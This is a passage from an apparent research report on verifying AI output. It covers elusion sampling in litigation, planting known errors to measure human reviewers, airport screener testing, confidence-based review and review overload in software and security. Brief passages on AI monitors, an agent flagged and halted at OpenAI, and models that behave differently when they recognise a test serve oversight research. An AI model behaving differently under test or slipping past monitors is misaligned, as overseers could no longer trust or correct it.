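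American courts already rely on sampling to decide whether one side in a lawsuit has searched its documents properly. Lawyers use keywords or software to pick out documents that may be relevant and set the rest aside. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents they set aside (the null set) to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. Blair and Maron sampled unretrieved documents in much the same way.

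In one dispute, the parties had agreed to search by keyword, and the defendants objected that sampling the null set (the documents the search had not picked out) would be costly and burdensome. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that Judge Johnston ruled this sampling, called an elusion test, both reasonable and proportional. The judge ordered a sample at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 points, which takes about 2,400 documents even for a very large collection, according to the e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. In a patent case over fans worn around the neck, another order required the company Deal Genius to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test on the documents the new search had not picked out (FindLaw has the decision).

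A low elusion rate can still mean that a search missed many relevant documents. In an example in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the sample puts the rate between 0.06% and 0.81%. At that rate, a discard pile of 100,000 documents would contain between 60 and 810 relevant documents. If the search had found 4,000 relevant documents, that would be between 83% and 99% of the total. The article describes this range as more than adequate to defend in court.

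Courts are now extending this approach to generative AI. At a legal technology conference in early 2026, a mock judge accepted a language model's document review because of its validation statistics. Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, objected to that reasoning and noted that no real court had yet ruled on the question. By August, a court had accepted LinkedIn's use of a generative AI tool, judging it by the same standard of reasonableness as older software. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made the review defensible.

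The method has critics within the field. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. If some documents marked relevant are not, the search found fewer relevant documents than it appears to have. A sample drawn only from what the software discarded also misses any relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. In the law firm Sidley's description of the Deal Genius order, the null set includes documents that reviewers rejected.

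Lawsuits are a relatively easy case for sampling. The law requires only a reasonable search, whereas a hospital could not accept 60 to 810 missed drug interactions. The opposing side also has a strong incentive to challenge a weak test. And the documents stay the same while lawyers sample them, whereas an AI system's work keeps changing.

### When the sample stops describing the work

A sample gives an error rate for the outputs it was drawn from, and that rate may not hold if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system gets 0.5% of routine cases wrong and 10% of complex ones. If complex cases are 5% of the work, its overall error rate is just under 1%. If they grow to 20%, the rate rises to 2.4% although the system hasn't changed. An organisation can guard against this by sampling each kind of case separately, but then it has to check a few hundred of each.

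Model updates raise the same problem more suddenly. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, argues that a change in the prompts, the mix of models or the people doing the rating calls for new validation. Strictly, 250 clean outputs from last month's model prove nothing about this month's, although they give some reason for optimism if the change was small. Having to start again after each change makes very low error rates almost impossible to prove by sampling. A system that produces 1,000 outputs a week would take 30 weeks to produce the 30,000 clean outputs needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

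Errors also tend to come in clusters, while the formula for a clean sample assumes they are independent. If 250 contracts come from 25 templates, ten from each, and any template the system mishandles leads to errors in all ten of its contracts, the sample contains only 25 independent tests. The upper limit on the error rate is then 11%, not 1.2%. Errors can also cluster in time. If a faulty update causes errors in 10% of outputs for one week, an audit of 250 outputs spread evenly over the year has about a 62% chance of finding none of them. The audit would still give a fair estimate for the year, but no warning to the people affected that week.

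Auditing difficult cases is a good way to discover what goes wrong, because errors are easier to find there, but it is a poor way to measure how often errors occur. Crayton tested a program that flags unsupported claims in chatbot answers, using another language model's verdicts as the standard. For one type of prompt, 67% of the program's flags were right in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, compared with 96% in a representative sample.

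Samples should come from real use, because specially made test cases may be easier or cleaner than everyday work, and some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. But nobody knows the right answers to real cases beforehand, so auditors have to work them out, and each output may take them much longer than an ordinary review.

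## How could an organisation set a threshold and test whether it is met?

To set a verifiability threshold, an organisation has to decide how many escaped errors it can tolerate. To test whether a system meets it, the organisation needs to know how often the system errs, how many of those errors its own reviewers catch, and how long they take. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one task and decide what counts as one output.
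2. Sort possible errors into grades of severity.
3. Set a tolerated rate of escaped errors, r, for each grade.
4. Estimate the system's error rate, p, for each grade from a random sample, and work out the detection rate that reviewers need, 1 − r/p.
5. Plant known errors in the reviewers' ordinary work, and record what they catch, what they wrongly flag and how long they take.
6. Compare the lower confidence limit of the measured detection rate with the rate needed.
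7. Compare the review load with the reviewers' hours.
8. Approve the use, narrow it or refuse it.
9. Test again when the system, the work or the reviewers change.

Several steps in this procedure come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), which recommends defining the class of error, planting known errors in cases that experts have otherwise verified, counting false alarms as well as misses, and repeating the test over time. The comparison of load with hours is Naito's capacity inequality. The separate limit for each grade, the use of confidence limits to decide a pass, and the choice between approving, narrowing and refusing are this report's synthesis. The procedure as a whole is untested.

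### Deciding what counts as an error

The unit used to count errors affects every later figure. Suppose a system extracts twelve facts from each contract and gets 1% of the facts wrong. If the errors are independent, about 11% of contracts contain at least one (1 − 0.99^12). A limit of 1% per fact is therefore much looser than a limit of 1% per contract. The sensible unit is usually whatever the next person relies on as a whole, such as a prescription or a signed summary.

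Each grade of severity needs its own detection rate because reviewers catch some errors more easily than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings four points off, 41% of those three points off and 29% of those two points off. In other kinds of work, the errors that are hardest to see may be the dangerous ones, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose.

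Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to put a figure on r. Lijo compares the minutes a tool saves with the minutes an escaped error costs whoever has to deal with it later. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks than unaided work pays for itself only if each error costs less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03). The same sum also gives a limit on errors:

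extra escaped errors per output ≤ minutes saved per output ÷ minutes lost per escaped error

If an escaped error wastes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, this organisation can accept at most 0.6 more of them per 100 outputs than its staff make without the tool. This method suits errors that mainly waste time. For errors that could injure someone, an organisation could instead start from the error rate in its staff's unaided work and allow no increase.

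An organisation should use the upper confidence limit for p to calculate the detection rate that reviewers need, because a sample that underestimates p by chance would otherwise set the required rate too low.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

Most organisations that use AI agents already have people reviewing the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. To measure how well those reviewers catch errors, an organisation can plant known errors in outputs that a panel has already found to be sound, then mix those outputs into the normal queue. The reviewers know that this happens but not which outputs contain planted errors. The software tracks every planted error and removes any the reviewers miss, so none reaches a patient or client.

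The test has to resemble ordinary work. Planted errors should make up only a few per cent of outputs, because people catch more errors when errors are common. Reviewers should have their usual caseload and the usual time to review it.

A higher detection rate doesn't always mean better reviewers, since they can also raise it by flagging more. Gan and Gan use a standard index from psychology that takes both rates into account:

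sensitivity index = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A team that catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of sound cases has an index of about 1.6. If it flagged more cases and its false alarm rate rose to 20%, it would catch 79% of errors with the same index. That may be worthwhile when errors are dangerous, but the extra flags take time. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the index has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a weak team from a strong one but too large to detect a small decline.

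Reviewers also have to act on what they notice. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often disagreed with the AI's rating without changing their own. An organisation should count an error as caught only if the final output no longer contains it.

Timing also matters if the output takes effect before anyone reviews it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that.

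An organisation can spot some warning signs without planting errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests tracking the length of the queue, the median review time against the time available, and how often reviewers override the system compared with its measured error rate. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer has never overridden it, the reviewer is probably not checking its outputs.

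### How airports test their screeners

Airports have measured baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) reports that airports insert fictional items into 1–4% of bags, partly to measure screeners and partly to keep them alert, since real bombs are extremely rare.

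The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids any hint that a fictional threat is coming, and requires the system to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. The European Commission's earlier *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for regular additions to the image library so that screeners would not become familiar with it. The performance requirements are secret because publishing them could help someone evade the checks.

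*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose scores fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Airport screening is a closer precedent for a verifiability threshold than the rules on hospital software or court filings, because screeners' permission to review bags depends on their measured detection rate.

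Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Testing guides recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score can affect someone's job, and reaching that took an average of 214 projections per screener. A reviewer of AI output who reads 200 items a week, 2% of them with planted errors, would need about a year to see that many planted errors. An organisation can therefore judge a whole team much sooner than it can fairly judge one member. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling the data and using a large library of representative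 threats.

Many AI deployments need a broader test than the airport rules provide. Some X-ray machines have software that clears simple bags without showing them to anyone, but EU law forbids it to clear a bag with a projected fictional threat. Every such threat therefore reaches a person, and the score measures only the screener's performance. Pistillo and colleagues propose a broader test for companies that use AI agents in their research. The company would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. An organisation that lets software decide what people see needs this version, because errors can also escape without ever reaching a reviewer.

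Pistillo and colleagues point to another precedent in American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### Are planted errors too easy to find?

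The main objection to this kind of test is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The measured detection rate would then be too high, and an unsafe use could pass.

There is good evidence for the objection. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, auditors also tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of them, a lower rate than for projected images. This may be partly because some projected images look odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34% of a sample showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A team that caught 90% of planted errors but only 79% of real ones would miss about twice as many real errors as its test implied.

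Studies of automated reviewers have found similar gaps:

- In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed computer-chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that the researchers had made by changing correct code. The real bugs came from language models, whose faulty code tends to look plausible throughout.
- *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a program that answers questions by searching a database. Checks by an LLM judge led it to withhold 70–90% of planted errors, depending on the type, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had really produced.

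It is best to plant real errors. *RTLReviewBench* recommends using real bugs, and an organisation could do the same by keeping every serious error it discovers, removing the identifying details and inserting the error into a similar output. Even a new deployment will have some real errors to use, because the sample used to measure the system's error rate will contain them. Each kind of error should be planted in proportion to how often it occurs. Planting only errors that reviewers once missed would make the test unusually hard and the team look worse than it is.

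This doesn't remove the problem entirely because, as Gan and Gan note, planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that were planted, and nobody can plant a kind that nobody has noticed. An organisation can get some idea of how far off its measured detection rate is by copying the airports' covert tests. If independent auditors recheck a random sample of reviewed outputs and find more errors than the planted-error results led the organisation to expect, it should lower its estimate of the detection rate.

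### Deciding whether reviewers pass

Suppose reviewers need to catch 90% of serious errors, and they catch 90 of 100 planted ones. They don't pass, because a team with a true detection rate of 84% would do at least that well by luck about 5% of the time. The lower confidence limit is about 84%, which is the figure to compare with the requirement. The reviewers may well be good enough, but the organisation has not shown it. Green's principle that missing evidence counts against adoption applies when a test is too small, as well as when there is no test.

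An organisation can respond by planting more errors, which narrows the interval around the measured detection rate, or by improving the system so that reviewers need to catch a smaller share of its errors. It has to decide how many errors to plant before testing starts, so that it doesn't keep testing until it gets a lucky result.

### Choosing what to review by confidence

If the load exceeds the reviewers' hours, the organisation could review only some of the outputs. The obvious choice is those with the lowest confidence, which requires a confidence signal for each output. Ahuja measured how much this could reduce reading in a financial firm.

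The six tasks were extracting facts from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under financial regulations, summarising filings, and comparing several filings. Ahuja ran each task on four models in three set-ups, which gives 72 configurations, and repeated each run three times. Fifty-seven configurations passed a single demonstration, but only 32 met Ahuja's stricter requirements for accuracy, consistency, citations and stated confidence. At least 95% of cited passages had to appear in the source, and stated confidence had to score at least 0.70 for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

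Ahuja then worked out how much of each configuration's output people would have to review to keep the errors left over to 1%:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share needing review | Configurations that stayed within 1% | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

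In the plain set-up, people have to review everything because they have no basis for choosing what to skip. Asking the system to cite its sources and state its confidence roughly halved the reading but didn't make the answers more accurate. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would have to do. Choosing the cut-off with hindsight would have made the share needing review look like 40% instead of 49%.

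Having the system check its own answers cut review by another 5 percentage points but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. Ahuja describes this as the only set-up that failed to hold the error limit. That seems too harsh, because the set-up without self-checking also exceeded the limit in three of 20 configurations, and a difference of one configuration is too small to show that either set-up holds the limit better.

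These savings don't apply to every task. When the systems summarised real filings, their confidence scored 0.52, so it was almost useless for identifying which claims were wrong. The study also has only one author, and four of its six tasks use artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so results on real work would probably be worse. Most importantly for a threshold, no human reviewers took part, and the 49% holds only if people catch every error in the part they read.

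Ahuja's answer key also contained a mistake, so two models were marked wrong when they were right. Ahuja noticed only because the results looked implausible. A planted error can likewise turn out not to be an error, so a second expert should check each one.

### The risk in what nobody reads

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula for the error rate among the outputs that people skip. Let b be the share of outputs that people review, and R the share of all faulty outputs that fall within that reviewed part. Then

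error rate in the unreviewed rest = p × (1 − R) ÷ (1 − b)

If 5% of outputs are faulty and people review the half that contains 90% of the faulty ones, the error rate in the unreviewed half is 0.05 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 1%. If they had chosen which half to review at random, it would have been 5%.

Gulati and Wunder's formula covers only the unreviewed outputs, and reviewers also miss errors in the outputs they read. Including both gives

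escaped errors as a share of all outputs = p × (1 − R × d)

If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty outputs they see, the rate of escaped errors is 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or 1.85%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are faulty. The reviewed half contains 450 of them, of which reviewers catch 315 and miss 135. The unreviewed half contains the other 50, so 185 escape in total. Most of these are in outputs that somebody read, so this organisation would gain more from better reviewers than from a better confidence signal, although even perfect reviewers would not catch the 50 they never see.

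In the error condition, R × d replaces d. Here R × d is 63%, so an organisation that reported only its reviewers' 70% would overstate its protection.

How well a confidence signal works depends on how much people can review. Gulati and Wunder compared two signals from small language models solving maths problems. One was the model's own judgement of its answer, and the other came from a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On one model and set of problems, a standard overall score like Ahuja's showed no clear difference between them. But when people could review only 5% of answers, the classifier picked out 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. The overall score averages performance across every possible amount of review, so an organisation should measure R at the amount its reviewers can handle.

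An organisation also can't measure R unless people check a random sample of the outputs they normally skip, which takes up some of the time saved. But too small a sample can increase the total amount of review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a rule that lets software decide a fraud case alone only if recent audits support it. On one set of transactions, people had to review 23.2% of cases in total when the audit rate was 10%. The total was 27.0% at a 5% audit rate, because there was too little evidence to let the software decide as many cases alone, and 37.6% at a 30% audit rate, because the audits themselves added so much review.

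### When to test again

A pass applies to one system, one kind of work and one group of reviewers. The organisation should therefore test reviewers again when the model is updated, the mix of cases changes, the staff change or reviewers have less time for each output. A model update or a new mix of cases can also make an old error rate unreliable, and Gulati and Wunder say that a confidence signal needs new validation after a change to the model or the data.

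Even an upgrade that makes the system more accurate should trigger a new test. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. This reviewer checks less as the system improves, so the share of outputs with a missed error stays the same until the system is accurate enough for the reviewer to stop checking. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. When the system's error rate drops from 5% to 2%, the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 83% to about 58%, and about 0.85% of outputs still contain a missed error.

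Nobody has directly tested this prediction about people, but Lijo tested an AI reviewer and found that it checked much less after being told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the drafts' true reliability.

One trigger is that reviewers start to catch nearly all the planted errors, which could mean that they have improved or that they have learned to recognise those errors. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%. An organisation should also retest at fixed intervals, because skills can fade without any visible change. Gan and Gan cite the rules for American nuclear reactor operators, who take an operating test every year and must complete 40 hours under supervision if they fall short on recent practice.

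An organisation needs records to notice these changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether and how people reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. A rise in defects found after review is a strong reason to retest.

### A case that passes on detection and fails on capacity

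Suppose a hospital group wants an AI system to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. The figures in this example are invented. Each letter counts as one output, and the most serious grade of error is a wrong medicine, dose or allergy. The group finds such an error in 0.6% of the letters its doctors write unaided, so it sets r at 0.6%.

A panel checks 1,000 random drafts and finds a serious error in 20 of them. The estimated error rate is 2%, with an upper confidence limit of just under 3%. If the organisation uses 3%, reviewers need to detect 1 − 0.6/3, or 80%, of the drafts with serious errors.

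The group then runs a 20-week pilot in which three reviewers handle 500 letters a week. Each week the group plants one serious error in each of ten letters, with most of the errors copied from real failures. Reviewers remove 174 of the 200 planted errors, or 87%, with a lower confidence limit of about 82%. They take 9 minutes per letter on average, including time spent on false alarms.

The full service would produce 1,000 letters a week. The group wants to keep planting errors in 2% of them, and reviewers must reread those 20 letters without the errors. That makes 1,020 readings at 9 minutes each, or 153 hours, but the group's five reviewers have 26 hours each, or 130 in total.

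| Condition | Needed | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | At least 80% | 87% (lower limit 82%) | Pass |
| Review time per week | At most 130 hours | 153 hours | Fail |

The group can't approve the full service as planned. Telling reviewers to read faster would fit the work into 130 hours, at about 7.6 minutes per letter, but the 87% came from reviewers who took 9 minutes. It has several better options:

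- **Add a reviewer.** Six people have 156 hours, which is just enough until one of them is ill.
- **Limit the volume.** The present team can review about 840 letters a week, and doctors would write the rest.
- **Make checking quicker.** The software could show the relevant line of the patient's record beside each medicine. The group would then have to repeat the test to see whether reviewers still catch enough in 7.6 minutes.
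- **Use a more accurate system.** If the upper limit on the error rate fell to 1.5%, reviewers would need to catch only 60% of serious errors, and a faster reading might be enough. This also needs a new test.
- **Skip the safest letters.** The team has time to review about 85% of letters. With a detection rate of 82%, those would have to include about 98% of the serious errors to meet the limit, which is a lot to ask of a confidence signal.

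The group could also refuse the system, but that might not save any time. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a letter unaided, 1,000 letters take about 333 hours a week. The system would free those hours, and moving 23 of them to review would cover the shortfall in review time. The group will find that hard if it has already cut the doctors' posts to pay for the software.

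## What happens when output grows faster than review capacity?

The hospital group in the last example could decide how many discharge letters its AI system wrote. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals have much less control over how much they receive, because almost anyone may send them work and AI has made that work easy to produce. Naito models what happens to such an institution if submissions keep growing.

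### Why hiring buys little time

Naito assumes that review load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage every year. Review capacity grows by a fixed number of hours, since an institution can recruit and train only so many people at a time. Percentage growth eventually overtakes growth by a fixed amount, however far behind it starts. Load first exceeds capacity after t years, where

t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)] ÷ ln(1 + g)

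The yearly growth rate of load is g, s is starting capacity divided by starting load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of starting capacity. Because t appears on both sides, solving for it takes trial and error unless capacity is fixed (a = 0), in which case the second logarithm disappears.

Hiring raises s or a, which both sit inside logarithms and so have a weak effect. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is fixed, doubling capacity delays the date by ln(2) ÷ ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in load delays it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate multiplies the time left instead of adding a set number of years to it:

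| Change | Years left if capacity starts at twice the load | Years left if it starts at ten times the load |
|---|---|---|
| None (load grows 30% a year, no hiring) | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Hire 10% of the original staff every year | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| Double capacity once | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Halve the growth of load to 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Cut the growth of load to 5% | 14.2 | 47.2 |

An institution already using half its review capacity gains about as much from doubling its staff as from halving growth, so the case for slowing growth is strongest where there is still plenty of spare capacity or where growth can be cut sharply. Eleven years is a long time in AI, so an institution that could gain that much time with better tools would be right to do so, even though in the model the tools only postpone the shortfall. To keep up by hiring alone, it would have to increase its staff by 30% every year, and a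 team of 100 would grow to almost 1,400 in ten years.

More accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

Naito limits the argument to settings where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish whether an output is right, a person or organisation is answerable for mistakes, and anyone can submit. The argument does not cover a hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload and may be able to keep up by strengthening review.

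The model is also uncalibrated. Good evidence shows that submissions are increasing in some open fields, but nobody has measured whether each one is taking longer to review. The model's conclusion depends on load growing at a compound rate for years. If load levelled off instead, hiring would have time to catch up.

### Capping what reviewers receive

Naito proposes that institutions limit the work that reaches reviewers. An office might cap review at 100 hours a week and carry unfinished work over to the next. Each submitter could send in a limited number of items per period after proving their identity. A program would also score each item on features it can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. In the simplest version, an application with twice the usual number of each scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8.

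The program does not assess the quality of the content. Having people do so would use up the time the cap is meant to protect, and an AI system could make the kind of error that reviewers are there to catch.

Submitters who exceed their allowance, or whose work scores too high, must spend time to get their work reviewed. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that checks identity for two hours times the ratio of their score to the limit, so a score eight times the limit means a 16-hour wait. A fee would be simpler, but one large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people.

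The cap ensures that reviewers aren't overloaded, but it doesn't guarantee prompt decisions. If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the institution must admit an ever smaller share of submissions or let the queue grow without limit. In Naito's simulations, half of demand exceeds capacity after ten years even with the full scheme, compared with 82% if the institution only strengthens review. The scheme makes visible the rationing that overloaded reviewers would otherwise do without telling anyone.

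Waiting is hardest on people who are disabled, live far away or have little money, while a rich company can hire others to wait. Naito presents the scheme only as proof that one of this kind is possible and does not recommend it as it stands. In the simulations, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years, but most cases lose that advantage if submitters learn to game the score within about six years. The limit on submissions per person is more reliable because it directly slows the growth of load. Even simple limits can meet legal resistance. The US patent office restricted the number of claims in an application in 2007, then withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

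### Why a firm may not wait for its reviewers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that competition pushes firms that use AI for their own work to produce more, even though they could avoid overload by producing less. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge increase, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

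For those tasks, using the output unchecked can be the profitable choice, because the firm keeps the gains and other people bear some of the harm. Suppose each output is worth $10 to a firm and costs $15 to check. Two outputs in every hundred contain an error that does $1,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $100. The firm then has these options:

| Choice | Firm's gain per output | Gain per output, counting harm to everyone |
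|---|---|---|
| Check every output and catch every error | −$5 | −$5 |
| Use every output unchecked | +$8 | −$10 |
| Don't use AI for the task | $0 | $0 |

The firm does best by skipping review, although society as a whole would be better off if it left the task alone. A rival that waits for its reviewers loses business. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, unchecked use would cost it $10 per output, so it would stop. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms bear more of the risk, and public investment in ways to verify AI output.

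This explains why overload can occur even where Naito's model doesn't apply. The firm controls its own output and lets it outgrow review anyway. But the argument is theoretical and assumes that checking stays expensive. If better tools made checking cheap, firms would have less reason to skip it.

### What happened in software

The best evidence comes from software companies because they record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. They reached that target about ten months later. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on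 each reviewer doubled.

People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%. Reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and most of the extra work they took on was approving changes without comment. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, roughly nine times as many passed with no human review. Automated reviewers looked at about 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

Yet developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may not have been catching many errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. Reversals are a crude measure because they count only the errors that somebody notices and decides to undo. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out defects that build up slowly.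 The hidden costs that Catalini and colleagues predict would be hard to see in data like these.

Many reviewers say they have become less thorough. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said easier. Some 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling with review may have been more likely to answer.

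Review has weakened more for some contributors than for others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. For contributors running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, so AI explains only part of the gap between them and other contributors.

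Much of the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adopting the full range of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

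Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a single stage of production where both inputs start with equal weight, doubling the AI output while human effort stays the same would raise the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by at most 26%.

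This counts against the idea that firms rush to release whatever AI produces, since much of it is evidently delayed or never released. But review may not be the bottleneck. Developers may have decided that many of the extra projects weren't worth releasing, and the study can't measure software quality directly.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that large organisations were short of review capacity before agents began writing code. In a codebase that spans many repositories, the full set of tests may be too slow to run on every change, and no reviewer sees the whole system.

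### What happened in security

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they must understand each report, decide whether it matters and write a fix. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and says it has not reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

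The next queue forms at the maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, has a message quoting the same dashboard in May:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers fixed flaws faster than before, and the share they fixed doubled, but the backlog still tripled. Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the true growth in reports may differ. Some of the backlog is also recent, and fixes take time even when nobody is overloaded.

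VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared that count with Anthropic's figures and found that only part of the criticism held up.

Nearly all the reviewed findings were real, so accuracy is not the main problem here. Better AI can make reports quicker to judge, but as Naito points out, a true report still needs a response, and a more accurate system produces more true reports.

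When reports are passed on without an outside check, maintainers have to do the checking. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. That result isn't directly comparable with the 94.2%, which includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

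Companies that repair their own products did better. In an early update on the programme, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies can assign paid staff to the work, while a volunteer project can't hire people when reports arrive. The companies may not have cleared their queues, but their capacity to fix flaws clearly rose with the load.

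Anthropic also limits volume to some extent. It considers how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact, and its newer service scans only projects that sign up, as Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains.

### What happened in publishing and patents

Journals and patent offices most resemble the open institutions in Naito's model, but there is less evidence about them. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. These were one-off increases, so they do not show that output will grow that fast every year.

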